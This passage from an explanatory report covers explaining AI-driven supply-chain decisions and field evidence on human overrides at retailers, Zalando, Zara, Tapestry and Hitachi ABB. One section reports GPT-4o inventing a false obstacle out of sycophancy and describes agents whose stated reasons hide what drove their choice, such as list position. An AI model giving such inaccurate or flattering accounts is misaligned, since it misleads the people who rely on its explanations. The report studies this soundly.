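| Why is there no workable plan, and what would fix it? | 84.6% | 89.7% |
| What does the plan say about this item? | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| How sensitive is the cost to a small change? | 94.4% | 94.4% |
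| What if this input changes? | 94.9% | 87.2% |
| Why not this alternative? | 54.1% | 78.4% |
| All questions | 83.1% | 88.9% |

The what-if figures differ by only about three questions. The low scores for "why not" matter more, because a buyer who disagrees with a recommendation is most likely to ask that type of question. The language model had to write the constraint itself for "why not" questions, while for the other four types it only had to choose a ready-made function and fill in the details. When the researchers removed the ready-made functions, o3's accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4% to zero. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but a company can still get more reliable answers by building the common calculations in advance.

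OptiChat also refuses to answer some questions. If a planner asks for a shadow price in a model with whole-number decisions, it explains that the method doesn't apply and suggests a specific what-if question instead, which is more useful than giving a wrong figure.

### What the planner sees

According to Supply Chain Management Review, several large planning suites used machine learning by 2023, including those of SAP, Blue Yonder, Kinaxis and o9. Factor displays like Anaplan's and importance scores like SAP's are easy to read, but they often leave out what the baseline means and how certain the amounts are.

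Newer tools return a written report. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) includes a sample in which a planner asks for an analysis of one product's poor performance in a month, with a target of filling 90% of demand. The report lists ten shops, all of which met the target, compares their stock levels, and ends with "No definitive root cause identified within predefined indicators". This is a good answer, since there was no shortfall to explain. The wording also shows that the tool looked only for causes listed in advance, so it would give the same answer for a new kind of problem.

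For the pump maker, a short display could cover both the prediction and the plan. It might read: "Supplier A: 28% chance of lateness, against 10% for all orders. Recent lateness +9.5, port congestion +7, order size +1.5. Supplier B is $900 cheaper after allowing for delays. A would be the better choice below 25%." A buyer who has heard about A's second furnace can see that the news could change the decision, because A's risk is only three points above that threshold. The buyer could not tell this from the bars alone. Cohen and colleagues write that managers still have to check whether an optimiser's assumptions fit the current situation. One assumption here is that a stopped line costs $30,000, and the display would have to include that figure for the buyer to check it.

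### Reasons written by a language model

An AI agent that picks a supplier can also write a reason for its choice, but no calculation connects the two, although the reason may look like a factor display. Shapley values have to add up to a fixed total, so a display that omitted port congestion would be 7 points short. An agent can write "I chose B because it is more reliable" even if it would have chosen whichever foundry came first in the list.

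Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o a course plan and the data, then asked why the plan didn't put the programming course in semester 3. Semester 3 would have been just as good, but the model falsely replied that the change would break the timing of prerequisites for other courses. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to assume. A buyer who asks "why can't we use supplier A?" may likewise get an invented obstacle even if the company could use that supplier.

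This was one example from an early 2025 model, which was explaining an optimiser's plan instead of its own choice. Still, it shows that fluent reasons can be wrong even when all the necessary data are available.

Calculating the reasons before a language model explains them does much to prevent invented claims. In the OptiChat tests, the researchers saw none when the model put the results of ready-made functions into words, provided that it had chosen the right function and details. Omissions are harder to prevent. When Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full set of conflicting rules as a list, its explanations of course plans mentioned only 64% of them on average. When they also described how the rules were connected, the figure rose to 84%, and for project schedules it rose from 69% to 85%. With fewer than five rules, the list alone was enough.

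The fuller explanations were not always easy to read. By a standard formula based on sentence length and long words, a reader would need almost 21 years of education to understand the ones about course plans. A buyer with 50 orders to approve might prefer to see only the two most important reasons, with a link to the rest.

An agent that makes the choice itself, without an optimiser, may have no list of rules to work from. The company can run an experiment to find out what drives the choice. Suppose the pump maker has an agent choose between two equally cheap and punctual foundries 400 times, listing them in random order each time. If position has no effect, the agent should pick the first foundry listed about half the time, give or take 5 percentage points. If it picks the first one 62% of the time, position affects its choice, even if its written reasons don't mention it.

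The company can vary the price and the foundries' ratings in the same way. If the second foundry has to be $2 cheaper before the agent chooses the two equally often, being listed first is worth $2 a casting, or $2,000 on an order of 1,000 castings. A buyer could not discover this from the agent's reasons alone.

The same approach can also test a reason the agent gives. If the agent's stated reason for choosing B is that B is rarely late, the company can raise B's chance of lateness from 5% to 15% and change nothing else. B's expected cost is then $50,500, above A's $48,400, so an agent that weighed lateness properly would switch to A. If the agent still chooses B, some other factor is driving the choice.

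These experiments are easier to run on software than on people, because a buyer would notice being asked the same question 400 times. But they measure influence over many choices and cannot prove why the agent picked B on a particular occasion. The results also apply only to the version tested, so the company has to repeat the experiments when the language model's supplier updates it or someone rewrites the agent's instructions.

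## Field evidence on whether human overrides help

According to the review formula, giving a buyer the final say helps only if the buyer corrects enough of the model's mistakes without spoiling too much good advice. A few companies have tested this by randomly choosing which of their staff's overrides to carry out and which to block. Most of the evidence comes from retail, where a company makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and soon sees what it sold. The main trials tested software that forecasts demand or optimises stock and prices, not language models.

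### Experiments that blocked some overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied an American car-parts retailer. Its software used sales histories, local car registrations and the weather to identify slow-selling parts that each store should stop stocking. Buyers could keep a part on the shelf anyway, and according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet they overrode the software 71% of the time. For 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others.

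The stores that followed the buyers' overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But the overrides raised profit by more than 23% on parts new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The loss came from mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

New parts have no sales history, so the software had little data to work with, but the buyers could ask their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its replacement parts and get them directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know which parts are selling before an independent retailer does. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers frequently discuss which parts are selling.

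A later trial at an American spare-parts chain found the opposite on average (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). In this trial, merchants could change the demand forecast, and an algorithm then made the stocking decision from the changed forecast. Their adjustments raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

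One possible reason is that the merchants changed an input instead of the final decision. At the pump maker, the buyer who has heard about supplier A's second furnace would lower A's estimated chance of lateness and let the optimiser compare the suppliers again. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* gives this idea some support. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, using human judgement to train a model produced more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust the model's output afterwards. But the two car-parts trials also covered different products at different times, so they cannot show that the type of override made the difference.

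Nearly all of the gain in the later trial came from a minority of the products. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues divide the 17,476 products into ten equal groups by the gross margin they had earned the year before. Adjustments raised profit in the top three groups, which had earned 91% of the margin, made no clear difference in four groups, and lowered profit in the other three. If the merchants had adjusted only the top three groups, the total gain would have been about 7% larger, and they would have had 30% as many products to review.

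The appendix also gives a test for whether adjustments reduce the random part of a forecast's error. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the person's adjustment, the variance of the final error is

**var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η)**

The adjustments therefore help only if cov(ε, η) is below −½·var(η). This means that for every 100 units people add to a forecast, the algorithm must have been more than 50 units too low on average. The merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the algorithm's error of −2,065, so the algorithm was on average 87 units too low for every 100 they added. They overshot a little, but 87 is well above the threshold of 50. A planner who added 100 units when the algorithm was on average only 40 too low would make forecasts worse, despite usually moving them in the right direction.

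Kesavan and colleagues stress that better forecasts did not always bring more profit. Adjustments earned more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, although they did not clearly improve accuracy for either group. The same size of error can also cost more on one product than on another. A pump maker that runs ten units short loses far more profit on a pump that earns $400 than on a gasket that earns $4.

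### Two trials at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion shop, gives its software more authority than the car-parts retailers did. Each week, a model forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, and an optimiser picks a discount between 0% and 70%. The optimiser's price takes effect unless a category manager changes it, so the human is on the loop. At the time of the trials, the managers' changes covered about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue. Managers could only lower a price, and they set the same discount in every country.

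*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked managers' price changes for a random selection of products. The first lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the worst half of the changes, as ranked by its own software on the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. The managers did not know about the experiment.

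The second trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every price change managers tried to make in the treatment group, regardless of the effect the software predicted. The table shows the effect on products whose prices managers had tried to change.

| Effect of blocking the managers' changes | First trial: worse half | Second trial: all changes | Second trial: worse half | Second trial: better half |
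|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

The managers' better changes clearly earned money, since profit fell by 32% without them. Their worse changes lost money in the first trial and probably did little good in the second. Zalando could not tell whether the managers' changes raised or lowered profit overall.

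The 237% figure is a poor guide to how much a company might gain by blocking bad overrides. Profit on these products was small, and about half of the sample, on one side of the median split, was making a loss, so a moderate change in profit became a huge percentage. Both trials were also short for fashion. Blocking a discount left Zalando with more unsold clothes, which it may have had to sell more cheaply later in the season. Two weeks of profit figures would exclude any such loss and so overstate the algorithm's benefit.

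The software could predict which changes to its own prices would do well. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the optimiser works within limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which protect Zalando from acting on wild forecasts. The software sometimes forecasts that a deeper discount than the limits allow would do better. A manager who makes that cut is doing what the software would have done without the limits, with some knowledge of fashion to justify the risk.

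They attribute the harmful changes to overconfidence and especially to the uniform discounts. A price cut that suits one country may be unnecessary in another, but an average product category contains about 39,000 products, too many for a manager to price country by country. A second group of managers had to approve the changes, but they approved up to thousands of products at a time and checked only the overall discount level. Such approval can keep a country within its budget, but it catches few mistakes on single products.

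Managers who are allowed to set prices can set them too high. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave store managers this power. They began to use it after two months and tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs, which significantly reduced the chain's sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

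### Why a company's own records can mislead

Few companies run such experiments. Most would use their records to compare cases where people overrode the model with cases where they didn't, which can easily give the wrong answer.

Suppose the pump maker's planner reviews 1,000 forecasts. The model's average error is 10% on the 900 forecasts for familiar pumps and 40% on the 100 for new ones. The planner changes only the forecasts for new pumps and cuts their average error by a quarter, to 30%. Yet comparing that 30% with the 10% error on the unchanged forecasts makes it look as if the planner tripled the error. The comparison is misleading because of *selection bias*, since the planner changed only the forecasts that were hardest to get right.

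People can also look too good because they choose which predictions to override. If a planner changed only the predictions for familiar pumps and raised their error from 10% to 12%, that 12% would still look good next to the model's 40% error on new pumps.

Scoring the planner and the model against the same sales avoids this problem for demand forecasts, although a planner who raises a forecast also causes the company to stock more and perhaps sell more. Fildes and colleagues examined forecast adjustments in 2009, well before today's machine-learning systems. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's summary, the effect on accuracy depended on the company and on the size and direction of the adjustment. A company should therefore score adjustments separately by size and direction, since a single average could hide a type of adjustment that makes forecasts worse.

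*Against Your Better Judgment?* combined a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies and concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited such adjustments.

When a company decides on stock, prices or suppliers, it sees only the result of the option it chose. The 2020 car-parts experiment avoided this problem by carrying out an override in one store and ignoring it in another. Without an experiment, researchers have to estimate what would have happened under the other option.

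FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes such a study by Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers, again at a car-parts retailer. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000. In one product category, managers overrode the model's stocking advice in 48% of cases. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were overrides that managers probably should not have made, so only about one override in five was justified. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted advice they might have improved.

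In the same study, managers were more likely to override the model on new parts and parts with volatile demand, where the model is weakest and their own judgement added most. This selection makes raw comparisons unreliable.

Some statistical methods can partly correct for outcomes that nobody sees. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed one for bail decisions, where a court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Bail is very different from purchasing, but the result is a reason to score reviewers individually where each makes enough decisions, since a few may override well even if most do not.

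### Store orders, boxes and staff schedules

Automatic ordering is the retail task closest to the pump maker's replenishment, and studies of it disagree about why people intervene. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) concluded that giving store managers discretion over orders may raise profits because the managers have better information than the system. A 2022 talk abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab instead attributes store managers' interventions to behavioural biases. It describes managers who delayed recommended orders, placed orders the system had not recommended, and increased the quantities when they did follow it.

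The two accounts could describe some of the same actions. A manager who orders a day early may be anxious about empty shelves, or may know that nobody will have time to unpack the delivery tomorrow. The order record looks the same either way, so to tell the two motives apart, a company has to ask for the reason when the manager makes the change.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, separated good reasons for overriding an algorithm from bad ones at the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. The algorithm told workers which box to use and how to pack it, and they departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they used a smaller box because they knew that some items fold or compress, which the algorithm did not account for. At other times they used a larger one because they found the instructions too difficult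 or too much trouble. Overall, the departures increased packing time.

Alibaba responded with a new version of the algorithm that predicted which packages workers would probably move to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm, and packed them 4.5% faster on average. The trial shows that a company can use its override records to improve the software even when the overrides are mostly unhelpful, but it didn't test whether Alibaba should allow overrides.

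Human overrides look more helpful in staff scheduling. The first chapter of *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024), written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examines how store managers can raise productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Drawing on this work and a related 2025 paper by Kwon and others, Cohen and colleagues report that managers often override these schedules and that the overrides are associated with higher labour productivity.

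Managers know about local conditions and individual workers, particularly new ones. They also know which rules they can bend. Many final schedules broke the availability limits recorded in the system, presumably because workers agreed when asked to take shifts they had ruled out, such as a Saturday. An optimiser that treats every limit as absolute cannot produce these schedules.

The association between schedule changes and store productivity is weaker evidence than the results of the car-parts and Zalando trials. A manager who knows the staff well may change more schedules and also run a more productive store for other reasons. The explanation is still plausible because it identifies specific facts that the software lacked.

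### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

Overrides helped most where the software had little history and the person had another source of information. In the 2025 car-parts trial, adjustments cut the average squared error of forecasts by about 60% for new products but barely changed it for established products as a whole. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were new. The merchants' advantage seems to have come from what suppliers told them, so a short sales history was not enough by itself. A buyer at the pump maker who has never spoken to a new foundry may have no more information about it than the model does.

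People were not very good at saving their overrides for such cases. Merchants in the 2025 trial changed the forecast for 82% of high-margin established products and 79% of low-margin ones, but their changes raised profit only on the first group. In the study that FM Magazine describes, the odds of an override were 10% higher for a new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers override 48% of the older parts, they would override about 50% of the new ones, a small difference given how much more useful their judgement is on new parts.

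The share of recommendations that people override is a weak sign of whether the overrides help. Buyers in the 2020 trial overrode 71% of recommendations and lowered profit, while merchants in the later trial changed about 80% of forecasts and raised it. A cap on overrides, such as 20%, would have reduced the losses at the first retailer but could also have removed the gains at the second.

Overrides also get worse when the person making them serves someone else's interests. FM Magazine describes a car-parts retailer that supplies both its own stores and independent ones, whose owners worry more about cash and tend to see the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but 7% of the overrides at the company's own stores reduced stock, compared with 37% at the independent stores, where managers often turned down parts that would probably have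 sold. Managers' interests within their own company can have a similar effect. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* cites a report that Amazon's warehouse managers repeatedly overrode staffing recommendations, particularly when the recommendations seemed to threaten their own area.

Huelden and colleagues suggest that companies use the algorithm's forecast to block the overrides that look worst. This takes little extra work because the company already has the forecast, and it would have helped Zalando in the first trial. But it works badly when the person knows something that the forecast leaves out. At the pump maker, the software doesn't account for the second furnace, so it would block an override that favours supplier A and saves $3,000 on average.

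A safer version would make the buyer give a reason before overriding a recommendation that the software rates far above the alternatives. If the reason is that A has started a second furnace, the pump maker can check that and enter it in the model. A reason like "I don't trust this number" can't be checked in the same way, and the evidence from mature car parts suggests that overrides based on general experience often lose money.

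### Supplier choice and production planning

None of these trials tested the choice of a supplier or a factory's production plan, so any lesson for the pump maker's castings is partly guesswork. The closest evidence on production planning is about assigning work to staff. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomized whether managers or an algorithm gave analysts their lists of cases. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. The managers apparently knew something useful about matching cases with analysts, much as Kwon's store managers knew their staff.

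The same experiment gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised timely completion by about 4 points, so a company may gain nearly as much from a simple deadline as from deciding who should assign the work. However, a factory differs from a government office in many ways. Machines work at more predictable speeds than analysts, and an optimiser can track thousands of jobs, more than any manager could remember.

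Lending may be the closest parallel to choosing a supplier, because a lender also judges applicants from incomplete files and never finds out how the rejected ones would have performed. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a 2025 field experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The combination did better than either alone in all four versions of the task. It did especially well when people overrode the algorithm because they noticed inconsistencies in its output. A buyer could look for similar inconsistencies, such as a low risk score for a supplier with a long record of late deliveries.

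Average results may also understate the value of a human veto, because a short trial is unlikely to include a rare disaster. *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's study of Zara's markdown system, mentions pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny each. A person who looked at those prices would have stopped them, but so would a simple price limit, which costs less and isn't subject to fatigue. These cases therefore support setting limits more than reviewing every decision.

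The pump maker could not determine whether overrides help by running its own experiment. Zalando's second trial produced 2.7 million daily records for products whose prices managers had changed, and the estimated effect on profit still ranged from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. A company that picks 20 new suppliers a year would need decades to get a clear answer.

The pump maker also learns very little from a single result. If the buyer orders from A and the castings arrive on time, that is weak evidence that the override was right, because the model gave A a 72% chance of being on time and the buyer gave it 85%. The pump maker would learn more by checking whether the second furnace exists and whether A's other orders have been arriving sooner since that furnace started up.

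## Field evidence on what happens when people are shown the factors

When a person makes the final decision, a company can try to improve it by changing what that person sees. Companies usually hope that a clearer screen will get planners to follow good advice. Factories have instead used factor rankings to work out which machine or setting causes defects.

### The old rule that Zara's managers kept using

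Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, ends each season with a clearance sale that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country decides the markdowns, normally once a week. In 2008, Zara began to introduce software that forecasts demand and recommends prices to maximize revenue. Managers could change any price, because Zara considered human oversight important. In a pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay also rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

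Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined about 374,000 of Zara's price decisions on women's clothing from seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the model's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where franchise companies ran them.

Before the software arrived, managers relied on a figure called rotation, which was how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. If a country had 600 shirts left and sold 100 a week, rotation was six weeks. If the sale had only four weeks to run, the manager would cut the price. Managers also cut prices to merge two price categories into one. Zara's rules did not allow merged categories to separate again, so each merger left the manager with fewer prices to set.

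This rule tends to sell all of a store's stock, which may not bring in the most money. Suppose a store has 100 coats and can sell 80 of them at €50 or all of them at €35. The lower price clears the stock but brings in €3,500 instead of €4,000.

The managers' overrides fit the old rule. In winter 2010, the software's median recommendation was to keep the price unchanged, while the managers' median markdown was about 20%. Managers became about one percentage point more likely to change the recommended price with each extra week the stock would last. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that such records cannot prove a particular bias. A manager who doubted the forecast for slow-selling clothes would have behaved in much the same way.

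The two groups of managers responded in opposite ways to having more prices to set. With each extra price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to depart from the recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. A company can't assume that busy reviewers will approve everything, because some may go back to a familiar rule that takes less thought.

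### What Zara added to the screen

The software's screen still prominently displayed stock and speed of sales, the figures behind the old rule. In summer 2011, Zara added a revenue measure, which showed a product group's clearance revenue so far as a percentage of the value of its initial stock at full price. If stock worth €200,000 had brought in €90,000, the measure would be 45. In summer 2012, Zara added a reference point, the same manager's figure for the same product group and week a year earlier. A manager with a 45 could now see that last year's figure had been, say, 49.

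Zara made each change in every country at once, so no managers kept the old screen for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca instead used a method called *difference-in-differences*. They treated the franchise managers as the group that received the change, because these managers had no part in designing it and were its main target. Managers of Zara's own stores, who had given feedback on the screen and helped improve it, served as the comparison group. The basic calculation is

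**(franchise adherence after − before) − (own-store adherence after − before)**

Suppose adherence rose from 46% to 58% among franchise managers and from 61% to 63% among the others. The estimated effect would be 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 2 removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a season in which demand was easy to forecast. The method assumes that adherence would have changed by the same amount in both groups if Zara had not changed the screen.

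The revenue measure alone had no significant effect on the franchise managers' adherence. The estimates were between 1 and 2 points, though the data were also consistent with an effect of about 5 points. After Zara added the reference point, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to the comparison group, from a baseline of 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers couldn't interpret the revenue measure until they had something to compare it with.

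Average adherence had changed little in either group after the 2011 change, which makes the later jump more convincing. It also counts against the idea that any new item on the screen would have reminded managers to use the software. But the franchise managers started lower and had more room to rise, and they may have been about to catch up anyway. The estimate is too low, however, if the new screen also raised adherence among the managers of Zara's own stores, who saw it too. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call the results preliminary because Zara did not choose at random who saw the changes.

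They also found that the reference point raised adherence by 15.3 points among the quarter of managers who had followed the software least, and lowered it by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Part of this pattern would probably have appeared without any change to the screen. A manager who follows unusually few recommendations in one season, perhaps because of strange weather, will tend to follow more in the next, and one who follows unusually many will tend to follow fewer. This drift toward the average can exaggerate the differences between the groups, but it poorly explains the rise in adherence among franchise managers as a whole.

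More adherence was probably good for Zara, given the pilot's results. The revenue measure improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013, but comparing the two winters can't separate the effect of the new screen from changes in fashion, the economy or the software. Average adherence stayed below 70%.

The two additions showed managers the software's goal and how well they were doing at it, but not the factors behind its advice, such as why it recommended keeping a coat at €50. This addressed the likely source of the disagreement, since the managers had been pursuing a different goal. Likewise, a buyer at the pump maker who always picks the cheapest casting might learn more from seeing this year's total cost of castings and stopped lines beside last year's than from a list of the factors behind supplier A's 28% chance of delivering late.

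### A simple model that staff overruled at Tapestry

Showing people more of a model's workings can also make them less willing to follow it. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report a field experiment with staff who decided how many of each product to send to each of a fashion company's stores. In the MIT business school article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

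For half of the decisions, the staff received recommendations from a model they could easily follow, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, plus promotions and holidays. This model was much harder to understand because it looked for patterns in the data instead of applying a rule someone had written.

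When the staff felt very uncertain about the decision, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the simple model's, and performed better with them. DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed similarly, so the better results don't seem to come just from better advice. According to Brown, when the staff overruled the simple model in such cases, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue.

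To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten who made the decisions, two managers and two who developed the algorithms. They arrived at two explanations.

They call one of them *overconfident troubleshooting*. Suppose a store sold 6, 9 and 12 handbags in the past three weeks, and the simple model gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It forecasts 9.9 handbags. An employee who expected 6 can see that last week's 12 accounts for most of the forecast, decide that a group of tourists must have visited the store, and cut the order. That explanation may be true, but seeing the formula makes it easy to invent one. In the interviews, staff described building such stories about how the model's inputs led to its outputs. They could not do this with the opaque model, so they had less to dispute.

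The other explanation is *social proofing*, in which people who are unsure follow others they respect. The staff could not check the opaque model's reasoning, but they knew that colleagues had helped develop and test it, and they could trust the judgement of people who did the same job. Brown quotes the researchers as saying that the combination of colleagues' involvement and the staff's inability to interrogate the model made staff accept it more.

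The sales results are some evidence for overconfident troubleshooting, because overruling the simple model should have raised sales if the staff had been finding real flaws in it. But a three-week average has the obvious flaw of ignoring a holiday next week. An employee who knows this has a sensible reason to distrust the model and may then change too many of its recommendations without overestimating how well they understand it, which would produce the same sales results.

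Social proofing is harder to check because the models differed in several ways. The opaque one used more data, was harder to follow and had been built with colleagues' help, and any of these could have made people trust it. A better test would use one model and split the staff into four groups. Half the staff would see how the model works, and within each half, some would hear that colleagues had helped to build it. If overconfident troubleshooting is the main cause, people who see the workings should accept less advice, whether or not they hear about colleagues. If social proofing is the main cause, hearing about colleagues should raise acceptance whether or not people see the workings. If DeStefano et al. are right about the combination, hearing about colleagues should raise acceptance most among people who can't see the workings.

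Staff in the experiment accepted the easier-to-explain model less often. This complicates the Gartner analyst's view that a company should automate a decision only once it is both explainable and accepted.

This evidence does not show that factor displays do the same harm. The simple model at Tapestry was easy to follow because its whole formula was short. A display of Shapley values usually explains a complicated model. Like the simple formula, it gives people amounts they can dispute, but it does not show how the model works. Neither the Zara study nor the Tapestry study compared planners who had such a display with planners who had the same model without it.

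Ratings of these displays are easier to collect. In *Explainable AI based Interventions for Pre-season Decision Making in Fashion Retail* (2020), three designers and three buyers at a fashion firm rated a system's output for 100 randomly selected products. They consistently trusted its Shapley explanations of sales more than its what-if charts, and generally found pictures of similar products from past seasons useful. Six people's ratings are weak evidence, and they measure how convincing an explanation seems, not whether it led anyone to design or buy better products. Tapestry's staff did worse with the three-week average, though they would presumably have rated it easier to understand.

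### How Hitachi ABB found two bad groups of machines

The best-documented factory case comes from Hitachi ABB's power semiconductor plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, where Senoner and colleagues used Shapley values to decide where engineers should look for the cause of defective transistor chips. Each wafer, a thin slice of silicon, goes through 200 processes before the factory cuts it into 62 chips and tests each one. Engineers find out whether a chip works only at this final test, so a machine can damage chips for a long time before anyone connects it with the failures.

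The researchers had 3,614 measurements, such as pressures, gas flows and scratch counts, for each of 1,197 production batches, which held about 1.8 million chips in total. To keep the real yield (the share of chips that pass) secret, the company rescaled it so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best scored 100. The average batch scored 82.1.

They trained a model to predict a batch's yield from its measurements. On 240 batches held out for testing, its predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 points for guessing the average yield every time. The model had learned something useful, but most of the error remained.

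Next they calculated a Shapley value for every measurement in every batch used for training. The importance of measurement j is the average size of its Shapley value φⱼ over all M batches, ignoring the sign:

**Φⱼ = (1/M) × Σ |φⱼ|**

The importance of process k is then the sum over all the measurements that belong to that process:

**Θₖ = Σ Φⱼ**

Suppose a process has two measurements, temperature and pressure, and the factory has made two batches. Temperature is credited with +4 points of yield in one batch and −2 in the other, and pressure with −1 and +1. Ignoring signs, the averages are 3 and 1, which add up to an importance of 4 for the process. If the calculation kept the signs, the pressure values would cancel and the process would score only 1, even though pressure seemed to matter in both batches. The measure is meant to find processes that make yield vary, because a factory can learn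 from the difference between its good and bad batches.

Only two of the 200 processes stood out. An implantation process, which adds impurities to change the silicon's electrical properties, scored 4.18, and an etching process, which removes material from the wafer's surface, scored 2.30. Of the rest, 159 scored below 0.1. The etching process had 173 measurements, and adding up many measurements can inflate a score because small accidental amounts accumulate. But the same two processes also scored highest when the researchers used a different type of model.

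The ranking didn't show what to change, because the measurements in these two processes were readings that nobody could adjust directly. The company's engineers suggested that the readings might depend on which machine had handled the wafers, so the researchers averaged the Shapley values for each machine. Two of the three implantation machines averaged −13.4 and −11.4 points of yield, while the third averaged +2.4. Among the four etching machines, two averaged −13.5 and −12.5, and the others averaged −0.9 and +1.6. The proposed improvement was to send this product through the best machine at each step and use the others for work where they seemed to do no harm. Hitachi ABB confirmed that this would not create new capacity problems.

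### What the experiment compared

Hitachi ABB then tested the proposal on a new batch of 24 wafers. It split them into four groups of six, so each group produced 372 chips, and treated the groups identically except at the two processes.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

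The control group went through the machine with the lowest average at each step. The gain of 47.8 points over this group is strong evidence that the choice of machine affects yield, because it was the only deliberate difference. The factory could expect a much smaller gain, though, since most ordinary batches had not gone through both of the worst machines.

The headline figure, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, is instead relative to the average of past batches. On the rescaled figures, the gap to 100 shrinks from 17.9 points to 14.0, almost the same percentage reduction. This comparison is closer to what a factory manager wants to know, but it is much less certain. Six treated wafers from one batch scored 86.0, and about half of all past batches had scored above 85.5. The treated wafers were therefore about as good as a typical past batch, and were better than the average mainly because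 some very bad batches had pulled it down. The factory would need results from many batches to show that the new routing prevents such bad ones.

Changing the implantation machine added 12.4 points when the wafers later went through the worst etching machine, but only 0.3 when they went through the best one. Senoner and colleagues explain that the gains aren't additive because a damaged chip can't be restored. But if the worst implantation machine ruined many chips by itself, those chips should still have failed after going through the best etching machine. The implantation machine may cause failures only in combination with the worst etching machine, or the 12.4 may partly reflect chance differences between two sets of six wafers. The experiment supports changing the etching machine far more clearly than changing the implantation machine, although implantation had ranked first.

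The ranking and the experiment measure different things, which partly explains why their results differ. A process ranks high if it explains much of the variation across all past batches, and the factory had used its bad implantation machines relatively more often than its bad etching machines. The experiment measured the effect on one batch. Engineers can use the ranking to find where past losses came from, but they need the experiment to predict what a change will do to the next batch.

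After seeing the results, the company's experts suggested that the worst implantation machines tended to contaminate wafers with particles, and that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers and damaged chips in four positions. The Shapley values had directed attention to two of the 200 processes but did not include these physical causes, which the experts proposed from their knowledge of the machines.

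### Whether the factor ranking was necessary

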